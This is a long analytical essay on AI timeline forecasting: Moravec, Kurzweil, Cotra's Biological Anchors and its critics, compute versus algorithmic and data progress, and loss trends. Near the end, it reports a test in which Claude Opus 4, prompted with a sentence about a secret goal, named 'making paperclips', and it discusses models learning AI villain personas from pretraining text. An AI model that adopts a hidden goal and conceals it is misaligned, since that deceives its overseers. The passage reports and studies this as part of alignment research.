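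Moravec was also close on price. He expected $1,000 to buy 10^14 operations per second in the 2020s. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card released in 2022, cost $1,599 and performs about 8 × 10^13 operations per second, or 5 × 10^13 per $1,000. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 10^16 by 2020 or 2023, which was too optimistic by a factor of about 200. If the price of computing halves every two and a half years, making up that shortfall takes 19 years.

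### Fast computers without human-level AI

By Moravec's estimate of the brain's speed, the world has had a computer as fast as the brain since 2005. No human-level AI followed in the next 15 years, so hardware alone is not sufficient. One could still argue that hardware is sufficient and Moravec underestimated the brain, but the true figure would have to be above 10^17 operations per second to explain the absence of human-level AI in 2020.

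The delay is weaker evidence against the idea that software will follow within a couple of decades, because Moravec expected software to follow cheap hardware, which arrived only in the 2020s.

The computation needed for training explains part of the delay. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 10^23 FLOP to train. Blue Gene/L, running continuously at full speed, would have needed more than 11 years to do that much computation. A computer fast enough to run a mind may therefore be much too slow to train one, even if its programmers know exactly what to do.

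It is too early to judge the predicted dates for AI itself. Moravec expected a robot with human intellect by 2040, and Kurzweil expected a machine to pass the Turing test by 2029. Kurzweil's date looks much more plausible than it once did. In February 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* placed most current forecasts of human-level AI between the late 2020s and the 2040s, with 2029 near the early end.

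Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) gives evidence for and against the forecasts' accuracy. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. But in April the best models could succeed four times out of five only on tasks that take a skilled person up to about three hours, and AI has not yet had a large effect on economic output or employment. A machine could pass a test of conversation in 2029 and still be unable to run a project that takes a person a year.

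### Cotra's calculation

The most detailed compute-based forecast is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, known as "Biological Anchors". Holden Karnofsky, on his blog Cold Takes, called it the forecast he found most informative about transformative AI. Cotra asked when some developer could afford the compute to train such a system, whereas Moravec had estimated only the compute needed to run one.

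Cotra began with the brain's computing speed, which her colleague Joe Carlsmith had estimated at between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP per second. Moravec's figure falls within that range. The middle of the range assumes 10^15 synapses, each passing about one signal per second, at about one FLOP per signal. Cotra assumed that AI would use compute a tenth as efficiently as the brain, so it would need 10^16 FLOP per second.

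To get from running a system to training it, she used several brain anchors, which Astral Codex Ten sets out:

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | FLOP to train with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | What a brain computes while growing up | 10^24 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Feedback within seconds or minutes | 10^30 | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback within hours or days | 10^33 | 30% |
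| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback after months or years | 10^36 | 15% |
| Evolution | Everything that animals' nervous systems have ever computed | 10^41 | 10% |

Cotra kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that all of these are much too low, as the research group Epoch AI explains.

The lifetime anchor multiplies the brain's 10^15 FLOP per second by the 10^9 seconds, about 30 years, that a person takes to grow up. It comes to only ten times the compute used for GPT-3. Cotra gave it little weight, and one reason to doubt it is that a baby's brain is not a blank slate, since evolution has already shaped it. The evolution anchor tries to include that earlier work:

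10^16 seconds × 10^20 animals alive at a time × 10^5 FLOP per second each = 10^41 FLOP

The figure for each animal is so low because most animals with neurons are tiny worms.

The three neural network anchors have the most weight. If each parameter, or adjustable number, in a network accounts for about 10 FLOP per second, a system running at 10^16 FLOP per second has 10^15 parameters, about 10,000 times as many as GPT-3. Cotra then used measurements of existing networks to estimate how much training a network that large would need. The estimate depends on the horizon, which is how long the system must act before anyone can tell whether it did well. Someone playing a slot machine sees the result in a second, but someone who starts a company may wait ten years. Each step up in horizon multiplies the compute by a thousand. Even with the short horizon, the Japanese supercomputer would have needed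 300,000 years to train the network.

In 2020 a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP, so the medium-horizon system would have cost $10^16, far more money than exists. Cotra expected three trends to close the gap:

- Better algorithms would halve the compute required every two to three years.
- The price of compute would halve every two and a half years.
- Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion by 2025, then double every two years, up to about 1% of a large country's GDP.

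As a rough calculation, if the compute required and its price both halve every two and a half years, each falls 256-fold in 20 years, and the cost of training the system falls about 65,000-fold, to $150 billion. By 2040, spending on one training run would have reached about $180 billion, so someone could just afford the system. Cotra's full calculation also includes anchors that require more compute, and wide uncertainty around each anchor, so its median date is later. She put the probability of transformative AI at 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

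### Three times faster than expected

Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten compared these assumptions with Epoch AI's data on what has happened since. He relied on John Crox's 2025 review of Tom Davidson's takeoff model, which shares much of its structure with Cotra's. Each figure is the factor by which a quantity grows in a year. The expected growth in physical compute follows from the other two numbers in its column.

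| | Cotra and Davidson expected | Epoch AI's data |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute in the largest training runs | About 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Effective compute | 3.6 | 10.7 |

Cotra's 2020 forecasts of spending and chip prices were fairly accurate, even though $1 billion for a single training run sounded extravagant at the time. She didn't account for training runs getting longer. Her forecast of algorithmic progress accounts for about three quarters of the total error, measured on a logarithmic scale.

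Alexander describes the distance to human-level AI as roughly twelve orders of magnitude, a factor of 10^12. At a constant 3.6-fold a year, crossing it takes 12 ÷ log₁₀ 3.6, or about 22 years. At 10.7-fold, it takes about 12. Starting from 2020, that is the difference between 2042 and 2032. (The slower rate gives 2042 instead of Cotra's 2052 partly because she expected spending to grow more slowly after 2025.)

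Cotra based her figure for algorithmic progress mainly on one paper, in which Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI measured the training compute needed to match AlexNet's 2012 performance. That compute had fallen 44-fold by 2019, halving about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI. She reasoned that researchers could aim directly at a narrow image test, but nobody could yet measure progress towards a transformative system, which might also require separate advances in vision, language and movement. She wrote that she had done "very little research" on this input and had spent less time on it than on any other main part of the model.

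Her caution accounts for only about a third of this particular error. If she had used the 16-month figure unchanged, she would have estimated that algorithms become 1.7 times as efficient each year, still well short of 3.0. The larger problem was that the figure measured progress on matching AlexNet, an easy task. Later researchers found that measured progress can differ tenfold between tasks, and that it is slower on easy ones because people have already found most of the improvements.

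Alexander reports that Crox's corrected version of Davidson's model predicts human-level AI in about 2030. Crox's new growth rates moved the date from about 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the change came from Crox's estimate that AI systems in 2024 could already do a few per cent of AI research, which implies that full automation needs far less compute than Davidson had assumed. Nobody has measured that percentage well, so the 2030 prediction's agreement with current forecasts is weaker support for the model than it looks.

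### Can compute date AI at all?

Eliezer Yudkowsky thought that better inputs could not fix the method. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* he argued that researchers look for the cheapest and quickest way to their next milestone. Cotra's route to human-level AI was to put a brain-sized network through ten trillion rounds of training. If that would take until the 2050s, he argued, researchers would probably find a different route first, not just a more efficient version of hers.

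Cotra's allowance for algorithmic progress is meant to cover such discoveries. Yudkowsky replied by applying her rate to the past. It implies that methods became around 50 times as efficient between 2006 and 2021, so someone with 2006 methods and 50 times the compute should have been able to reproduce any result from 2021. He thought this was absurd, since in 2006 researchers were only starting to work out how to train networks with many layers. The test suggests that Cotra's rate was too low, which Epoch AI's data confirmed years later, but it doesn't show that forecasts of this kind are impossible.

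Yudkowsky was less accurate about how far existing methods would go. In the same dialogue, he suspected that a scaled-up copy of the GPT design would level off not far beyond GPT-3. Developers have since changed the design, so nobody has run exactly that experiment. But they have kept making large gains with large neural networks trained first to predict text and then to perform tasks.

Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful. He argued that once a developer can afford the brute-force route, someone will take either that route or a cheaper one, so the estimate is a soft upper limit on the date and a new method would only make AI arrive sooner. Yudkowsky answered that this argument works only if the brute-force route can produce human-level intelligence,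 which he doubted.

Karnofsky's interpretation has support in the report. Cotra wrote that her model estimated when the necessary compute would be affordable. She thought it probably understated the chance of transformative AI in the long run, because people would have time to find other routes. In the short run she thought it overstated the chance, because developers would also need suitable data and time for testing. But after weighing reasons to move the result either way, she took it as a rough central estimate. The 2052 date may well prove correct as an upper limit, but if transformative AI arrives in 2030, being correct in this sense would not make the forecast accurate, since a limit of 2100 would be correct too.

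In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky claims that Open Philanthropy's views in 2020 centred on the median forecast in Cotra's report, which fell in the 2050s, and that bad timelines controlled funding. He presented this as his belief and asked others to check it. Open Philanthropy had already made AI risk a priority in 2016 because it saw a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036. Cotra's median did not stop it from funding the field, though it may have affected how much it spent and on what.

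### One or two inputs

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist objected that Cotra's elaborate model mostly repackaged an assumption that Moore's law would continue. If computing keeps getting cheaper for long enough, someone will eventually be able to afford almost any amount of it, even enough to rerun evolution. This main objection has mattered little so far, because chips have kept improving. In a remark quoted by Astral Codex Ten, nostalgebraist also said, almost in passing, that Cotra had based her forecast of algorithmic progress on one paper about image recognition and had "spent time on the wrong things". That forecast turned out to be the model's largest error.

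Alexander tested the model's sensitivity in 2022. He changed the weights on the anchors, cut the maximum spending to a tenth, lowered economic growth, slowed the fall in chip prices and sped up algorithmic progress. These changes partly cancelled out, because faster algorithms bring the date forward while lower spending and more expensive chips push it back. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065, which made the model look more robust than the test could show. Testing algorithmic progress alone would have been more revealing. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, later criticised Cotra for using single values for algorithmic progress and the fall in chip prices. With a range for each, the model would have given more probability to early dates.

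In 2026 Alexander partly defended Cotra's report. He argued that she had been right about the hardest part, since AI has improved through more compute and better use of it, at measurable rates. He also argued that her strange anchors did little harm, because the highest and lowest roughly cancel out and using only the medium-horizon network barely changes the result. He counted one important change in trend since the report, in 2024, when developers began to let models compute for much longer on each problem before answering. He thought this was too small to count as the kind of new method Yudkowsky had predicted.

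That last judgement is open to dispute. A model that reasons for longer can solve harder problems without a larger training run, so the quantity Cotra was forecasting does not include this gain. Todd reports that progress followed a faster trend after 2024, which he underestimated because he did not trust it to last. Yudkowsky did not predict this method, but it is an example of researchers finding a way to reach the next milestone with less training compute.

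A commenter on Astral Codex Ten raised the more basic doubt that social pressure might have fixed Cotra's conclusion in advance, without any intent to deceive. If she had used a higher rate of algorithmic progress, the commenter suggested, she might have adjusted something else until the date looked reasonable again. The commenter noted that when Cotra brought her median forward to 2040 in 2022, she attributed the change mostly to further thought and conversation, and that opinion around her had moved in the same direction.

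Alexander replied that Cotra had little freedom to choose the rate of algorithmic progress, because there was almost no other research on it. The commenter pointed out that her 2022 update made about five changes, none of which simply raised that rate, so she did have other ways to reach an earlier date. This shows that the model could be adjusted to fit a date chosen in advance, but not that Cotra did so. She pointed readers to the model's weakest input, which someone who had chosen the date first would have had little reason to do.

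### Did other methods do better?

Around 2020, other methods gave similar or later dates. The median on Metaculus, a forecasting website, was also 2052, though some of its users may have read Cotra's report. In an earlier survey, 352 AI experts gave a median of 2062 for AI that outperforms people at every task. If AI does arrive soon, Yudkowsky will have been more accurate. He had offered the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously, and he gave no calculation that others could check or reuse.

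Todd's article, published in October 2026, scores forecasts over a much shorter period, about 18 months. The general public and superforecasters, who have an outstanding record of predicting political events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that what they predicted would happen in six months took between six and 18 months.

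Forecasts were furthest off on mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast from more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty in about 2054. Less than two years later, OpenAI published its AI's solution to one. Todd had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%. He had also predicted that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, but the score reached 94% by September. His forecast of the length of tasks AI could complete was more accurate, and he may have been too optimistic about AI companies' revenue.

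He attributes his mistakes to forecasting a rate between the old, slower trend and the new one, and to misreading how scores grow. On the steep early part of the curve, going from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as going from 10% to 20%, so a low score can be much closer to a high one than it looks.

Some forecasts underestimated the pace of AI progress, but others were close. Epoch AI reviewed an AI Digest survey that asked people to predict benchmark results for 2025, and found that the median forecasts were mostly good. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The clearest miss was on a cybersecurity test, where AI scored 20 percentage points higher than predicted.

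AI 2027, a detailed scenario of very rapid progress published in 2025, instead overestimated the pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that its quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. Todd gives 70% to 90%. The scenario still underestimated revenue. It projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

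These results make it hard to blame Cotra's error on her use of compute, because people who relied on judgement also expected slower progress than occurred, even though they had four or five more years of evidence. The results don't show whether compute is a better guide than expert judgement over several decades. Forecasting a test score a year ahead is a different task from forecasting when human-level AI will arrive thirty years ahead, and Todd did not score a compute-based model alongside the others.

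### When the date is right and the argument is not

If a machine passes Kurzweil's test in 2029, his date will be right, but much of his argument for it will still be wrong. He expected a $1,000 computer to match the brain by the early 2020s, and engineers to learn the brain's methods from working models of its regions. But $1,000 bought far less computing than he predicted. Developers made up for this by spending billions on data centres, far more than he expected, so these two errors would have partly cancelled out. They got the software by training networks on huge amounts of data, without waiting for a map of the brain.

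A correct date would also be weak evidence for Kurzweil's method, because cruder methods give almost the same one. The writer Charles Platt observed that people always seem to predict human-level AI in thirty years. In 2001, Kurzweil said the software would take until around 2030, and Platt's rule would have given 2031. Vernor Vinge, who had no graph of 49 computers like Kurzweil's, wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Kurzweil and Vinge would both deserve credit for taking the possibility seriously when most people did not.

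Applied in 2020, Platt's rule would have given 2050, and Yudkowsky used this to mock Cotra's result. Her report is still more useful than a date that was right by luck, because she stated each assumption separately and gave it a number. Crox could replace her rate of algorithmic progress with a measured one and see how far the date moved. Kurzweil's allowance for software depended on how soon scientists would understand the brain, so no measurement of today's AI could correct it.

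## How much of the progress came from computing power?

Scott Alexander defended Cotra's report in February 2026, arguing that AI had improved since 2020 through more compute and better use of it. In December, however, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in what models can do in recent years. The same day, Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026).

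Part of this disagreement comes from using different terms and covering different periods. "Better use" of compute means algorithmic progress, and Kaplan was writing about recent years, not the whole period since 2020. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, so a run of 10^26 is still more than 300 times as large. But at Epoch AI's growth rate of 3.6-fold a year, the largest runs would have grown from GPT-3's size to more than 6 × 10^26 FLOP by 2026, and most of that year's Claude models used less than a sixth of that.

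AI companies usually keep these figures secret, and McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's. He credited much of the recent gain to algorithms but still called compute an important foundation of AI research. backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform* that the 10^26 figure includes post-training. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" allows for exceptions, and that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more. The disclosure is good evidence that a developer can get close to the frontier with less compute than people thought, but weaker evidence that the very best models no longer need larger runs.

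### How researchers divide a gain

To estimate how much of a gain came from compute, researchers need to know what extra compute does by itself, which they often measure with pretraining loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate" coming next. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct next word, averaged over all the words in a test text. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69 and 10% gives 2.30, so a lower loss means better predictions.

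Scaling laws describe how the loss falls as compute, C, grows:

loss = E + a × C^(−b)

E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never completely predictable. Researchers find a and b by experiment. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports a measured b of 0.093 for a modern language model. At that value, ten times the compute removes about 19% of the loss above E, and removing half of it takes about 1,700 times the compute.

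Better methods also lower the loss, but companies rarely publish how much compute each one saves, so outsiders infer the savings. They measure how much models improved, subtract what the extra compute should have contributed, and credit the rest to algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists estimate technological progress, as the growth that extra workers and machines don't explain. The share credited to algorithms also includes gains from better training data and any error in the estimated effect of compute.

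Researchers can also use test results instead of loss. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put many tests on one scale, which let them compare models that had never taken the same test. They estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year, compared with 3.0 times in the Epoch AI data that Alexander used. Davidson mentions rumours of tenfold gains a year at AI companies.

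Because compute and efficiency multiply each other, their shares of the growth depend on their logarithms. If training compute grows 3.6-fold a year, the division looks like this:

| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Share from algorithms | Share from compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's data, as Alexander used them | 3 times | 46% | 54% |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 times | 58% | 42% |
| Rumours that Davidson mentions | 10 times | 64% | 36% |

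Cotra's 2020 assumptions attributed only about 20% of the growth to algorithms. The forum post *My picture of the present in AI* gives a guess of 60% to 80%. Kaplan's claim that algorithms dominate is therefore plausible, but compute still accounts for more than a third of the growth in every row of the table.

### Data or models?

In these estimates, "algorithms" covers the text a model learns from as well as the design of the network and its training procedure. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, separated the two by experiment. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a model and a public dataset. They trained small models with combinations of recipes and datasets from different years, using up to 10^19 FLOP per model.

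The researchers couldn't compare these models by loss because the training data varied, so they used OLMES, a collection of ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. At 10^19 FLOP, improvements in data since 2019 made training 12.0 times as efficient, and improvements in models made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were largely independent, so together they multiply to about 44-fold. Data accounts for about two thirds of that on a logarithmic scale.

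The 2019 dataset, OpenWebText, contained about 9 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, people were building datasets from the whole internet and using a trained program to pick the text most likely to improve a model. Since builders now choose text partly for its effect on results, some of the measured gain may come from text that suits tests like these.

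The experiment was also tiny by current standards, since 10^19 FLOP is a ten-millionth of 10^26. Patel and Han suspect that data quality matters less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from both good and bad text. Developers who filter too strictly run short of text and have to repeat it dozens of times, which gives worse results than training on a larger, rougher dataset. The experiment also left out synthetic data, which is text that AI models write for training.

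Patel and Han also warn against concluding that work on models hardly mattered. They think its main value was making very large runs possible. As networks and computer clusters grow, the adjustments to the network can explode or shrink to nothing, memory can run out, and training can become too slow to finish. A change that prevents these problems may save almost no compute in a small run, which wouldn't have had them anyway.

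A 44-fold gain in six years is about 1.9-fold a year, much slower than the rates in the table. One possible reason is that many improvements help more in large runs than in small ones.

### Methods that pay off at scale

Gundlach and colleagues tested this possibility by removing modern features from small language models one at a time and measuring how much compute each had saved. Most had saved little. Together, all the changes they tested, including the switch from the older LSTM design to the transformer that developers use today, made training 7.9 times as efficient. (Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.) Even with published estimates for changes they had not tested, they could explain less than a 100-fold gain at small scale between 2012 and 2023. An earlier estimate for the same period was 22,000-fold.

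Larger runs explain most of the difference. When Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs of increasing size, the gap between them widened. To reach an easy level of loss, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer, and to reach a harder one it needed 29 times as much. Extending these curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, they estimated:

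352 (LSTM to transformer) × 3.7 (better balance of network size and data) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,360

The factor of 3.7 comes from correcting an early scaling law. In 2020 Kaplan, McCandlish and others advised developers to put most of their extra compute into larger networks. Later researchers found that data should grow just as fast as network size. This correction counts as algorithmic progress even though it is a rule about how much data to use, so people draw the line between data and algorithms loosely.

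For a developer with only 10^16 FLOP, the total gain may have been about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement Gundlach and colleagues attribute to Moore's law over ten years.

This is the strongest reply available to someone who holds the compute-centric view. If a method saves a lot of compute only in very large runs, a developer without much compute gains little from it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an extreme version of the idea, in which A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute:

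capability = min(A, T) × T

Suppose A and T are both 10, so capability is 100. Doubling A alone leaves it at 100, doubling T alone raises it to 200, and doubling both raises it to 400. Someone who assumed that capability was A × T would credit half of the gain from doubling both to algorithms, although better algorithms alone would not have raised capability at all. When two causes depend on each other in this way, no single way of dividing the credit is correct.

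The result also depends on which baseline researchers choose. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers that all use mixture of experts. The models' efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at a constant factor of two relative to ordinary transformers, so by that second measure there is no algorithmic progress.

The size of the effect is uncertain. The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and the figure of 352 depends heavily on how steeply the LSTM curve falls beyond the sizes tested. The total is also still 6.5 times smaller than the earlier estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). That paper reports almost no sign that the exponents in scaling laws had changed over time, but its evidence came from models that other people had trained while compute and methods were improving together,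 which makes their effects hard to separate. Gundlach and colleagues changed the method and the scale separately, so they produced better evidence that the effect exists, even if 352 turns out to be wrong.

Algorithms may also not need to depend so much on scale in future. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* raises the possibility that researchers developed methods suited to large runs because they expected to have more compute each year. If compute had stopped growing, they might have looked for methods that work at a fixed scale.

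### What pretraining loss leaves out

Patel and Han and Gundlach and colleagues studied pretraining only. Developers have since gained a great deal from post-training, and pretraining loss cannot register those gains because it describes the model before post-training begins. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, lists examples, with scores on an index of general capability that Anthropic uses:

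| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |

OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own computer code, so their losses can't be compared. Among OpenAI's models, o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. On a similar index from Epoch AI, o3 scores 147, and the best models without reasoning training gained about six points a year. At that rate, a 22-point gain would have taken them more than three and a half years.

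Pretraining still made a difference. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI did not train to reason at length, had a much lower loss than GPT-4o and scored 10 points higher. But o3, which started from a weaker pretrained model, scored 12 points higher than GPT-4.5.

These comparisons are evidence against forecasts based on pretraining compute alone. They don't show that compute stopped mattering, because reinforcement learning and long reasoning before an answer also use compute. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that switching to reasoning models helped as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though the models cost much more to run. According to Epoch AI, developers increased reinforcement learning, compute per answer and written reasoning within the same few months, so it is hard to tell which helped most.

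Progress sped up at about that time on three of the four measures Epoch AI examined. The exception was a set of machine learning problems in which models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not focused their reinforcement learning on conditions like these. If so, the extra compute helped mainly on the kinds of tasks developers used it to train for.

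The timing also suggests that Anthropic's recent acceleration, most of which METR tentatively attributed to AI assistance, may instead have come from scaling up the kind of training behind OpenAI's reasoning models, a year after OpenAI did. In a November 2026 comment on the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), the blogger nostalgebraist argued that each company had sped up about twofold only once. OpenAI did so in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic in late 2025. Nobody credited OpenAI's acceleration to AI agents, which were not good enough then.

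### The fall in loss since early 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wanted AI companies to use such figures to agree on limits to how fast they advance. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), from METR, fitted two straight lines to the data. Until February 2026, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. Since then it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, or 7.1 times as fast.

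Scaling laws don't predict this. If compute grows at a steady rate, the loss above E shrinks by the same fraction each year, so its fall should slow down. Compute must have grown faster, methods or data must have improved faster, or several of these must have happened together. Raschka asked for the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would help separate these explanations.

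AI may have begun to speed up research on pretraining. But gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a more ordinary explanation and criticises METR for leaving it out. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described the resulting model of March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. By then OpenAI also had far more compute than it had been using for pretraining, so it could follow with larger runs within months. The change in slope comes just before that model, which fits this explanation.

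In gw's account, the sudden fall is partly a delayed effect of ordinary growth in compute and ordinary human research. If so, the decline before 2026 was unusually slow, and the rapid decline that followed will not last. gw doesn't claim this is certain, only that it should be the default explanation until someone offers a better one.

The makeup of the training data could matter too. OpenAI measured loss on its own code, so a model trained on more or better code would do well on this test even if it had improved less at other things. Raschka mentions the share of code in the training data as one of the dull details that may bring future gains.

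Anthropic's figures include a marked drop in loss for an unreleased model from November 2026, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). That model also scored well above Fable 5.2, the best model Anthropic had released. This makes it less likely that only OpenAI saw such a drop, but one model is not enough to establish a trend.

OpenAI's scores on broad tests have not accelerated as sharply as its progress on loss, though one would expect them to if the fall in loss reflected much faster progress in general. In a note of 5 December, METR researchers suggested that models differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning, which could explain why the loss broke its trend and two capability indices did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes this as a hypothesis that METR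 had reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports. For now, the sevenfold figure measures how well OpenAI's models predict OpenAI's code, and it would be a mistake to treat it as a sevenfold acceleration of AI.

### Compute for finding better methods

The size of the final training run also leaves out the compute researchers use to find out which ideas work. A company can train a model with less than 10^26 FLOP after using far more on experiments. For example, researchers looking for better data can use compute to train models on different datasets and compare the results. Patel and Han report that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt has noted that many of the gains from better data look like the kind of progress automated researchers could make this way.

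Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula of Greenblatt's for this:

rate of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI makes labour ten times as productive and research compute stays the same, progress becomes about 3.5 times as fast. If research compute also grows tenfold, progress becomes ten times as fast. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute, because otherwise they can't test their ideas. When Tadepalli allows for this at Anthropic, AI's share of the acceleration falls from METR's 80% to less than half. The exact figure depends on how much research compute Anthropic added, but the objection applies to any estimate that attributes progress to algorithms or AI assistance without accounting for the compute used in experiments.

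Small experiments may also fail to reveal the best ideas. Gundlach and colleagues point out that if a method helps only at scale, researchers may see little benefit in a small test and abandon it. They may have to use a lot of compute to find out whether the method is any good.

A narrow version of the compute-centric view, which predicts a model's abilities from the compute in its training run, has therefore done badly. It can't explain how o3 got so far ahead of GPT-4o from nearly the same pretraining loss, or how Anthropic reached the frontier with smaller runs than outsiders had assumed. A broader version, which includes the compute for experiments, reinforcement learning and long reasoning as well as pretraining, is still credible. In this version, better methods depend on compute, so the two aren't rival explanations for progress. This is close to Moravec's argument in 1976 that researchers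 need powerful computers to find the right program as well as to run it.

Even the broader version makes a prediction that could turn out to be wrong. Gundlach and colleagues think that limiting the growth of compute could substantially slow algorithmic progress. But McCandlish expects that as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms, capabilities may improve faster even if training runs hardly grow. Compute has kept growing, so nobody has yet observed what happens when it stops.

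## Did the early view overlook training data?

Better training data has let developers use much less compute, but early forecasters gave it little attention. In 1997 Bostrom listed what an artificial brain would need besides fast hardware: the right learning rules, a suitable initial structure and "a rich flux of sensory input". He wrote that the input "is easily provided even with present technology", using cameras, microphones and touch sensors.

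Bostrom thought input mattered. He believed engineers could leave out most of the brain's inborn wiring, so the machine would have to learn most of what it knew from its input. But he assumed ordinary surroundings would be enough, as they are for a child. He did not discuss how much input the machine would need, who should choose it, or what unwanted lessons it might contain.

Bostrom considered having people give a machine its knowledge in written form. The CYC project had employed a team for more than a decade to type in facts and rules of thumb. He doubted that an approach needing so much human labour would convince sceptics that superintelligence was near. Developers have since avoided most of this labour by training models on text that people had already written for other purposes.

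Text also solves a problem that Bostrom saw with backpropagation. The method requires a measure of how wrong each output was, and he could not see where such detailed feedback would come from in the real world. In pretraining, the text provides it, because the model's guess can be compared with the actual next word. Even a small research model gets far more of this practice than a child could. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained the models in *Alignment Pretraining* on 500 billion tokens of web text, which would take a person nearly 3,000 years to read at 250 words a minute without a break.

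### What a model learns from human writing

To predict text well, a model has to learn a lot about the people in it. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job he secretly wants. A good prediction of what happens next depends on David's motives and on what each of them believes. A model trained on enough stories, arguments and advice therefore learns how people use ideas such as loyalty, fairness and harm, although nobody has defined them for it.

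Pretraining text also includes descriptions of AI. In one test, an experimenter asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other AI assistants, and began the model's reasoning with an unfinished sentence about not revealing its secret goal. The model completed the sentence with "making paperclips", a stock example in writing about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that Anthropic's post-training had rewarded this goal, and think the model drew on AI characters in its pretraining data. Because the experimenter's sentence strongly suggested a villain, the answer is evidence of what the model had learned about fictional AIs, not of a real plan.

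The robot that Bostrom imagined growing up among people might also have learned moral ideas, but unlike a language model, it would not have started out with thousands of descriptions of how AIs behave. Training on human writing could make alignment easier by giving a model human concepts, or harder by giving it bad examples to follow.

### The dispute over specifying values

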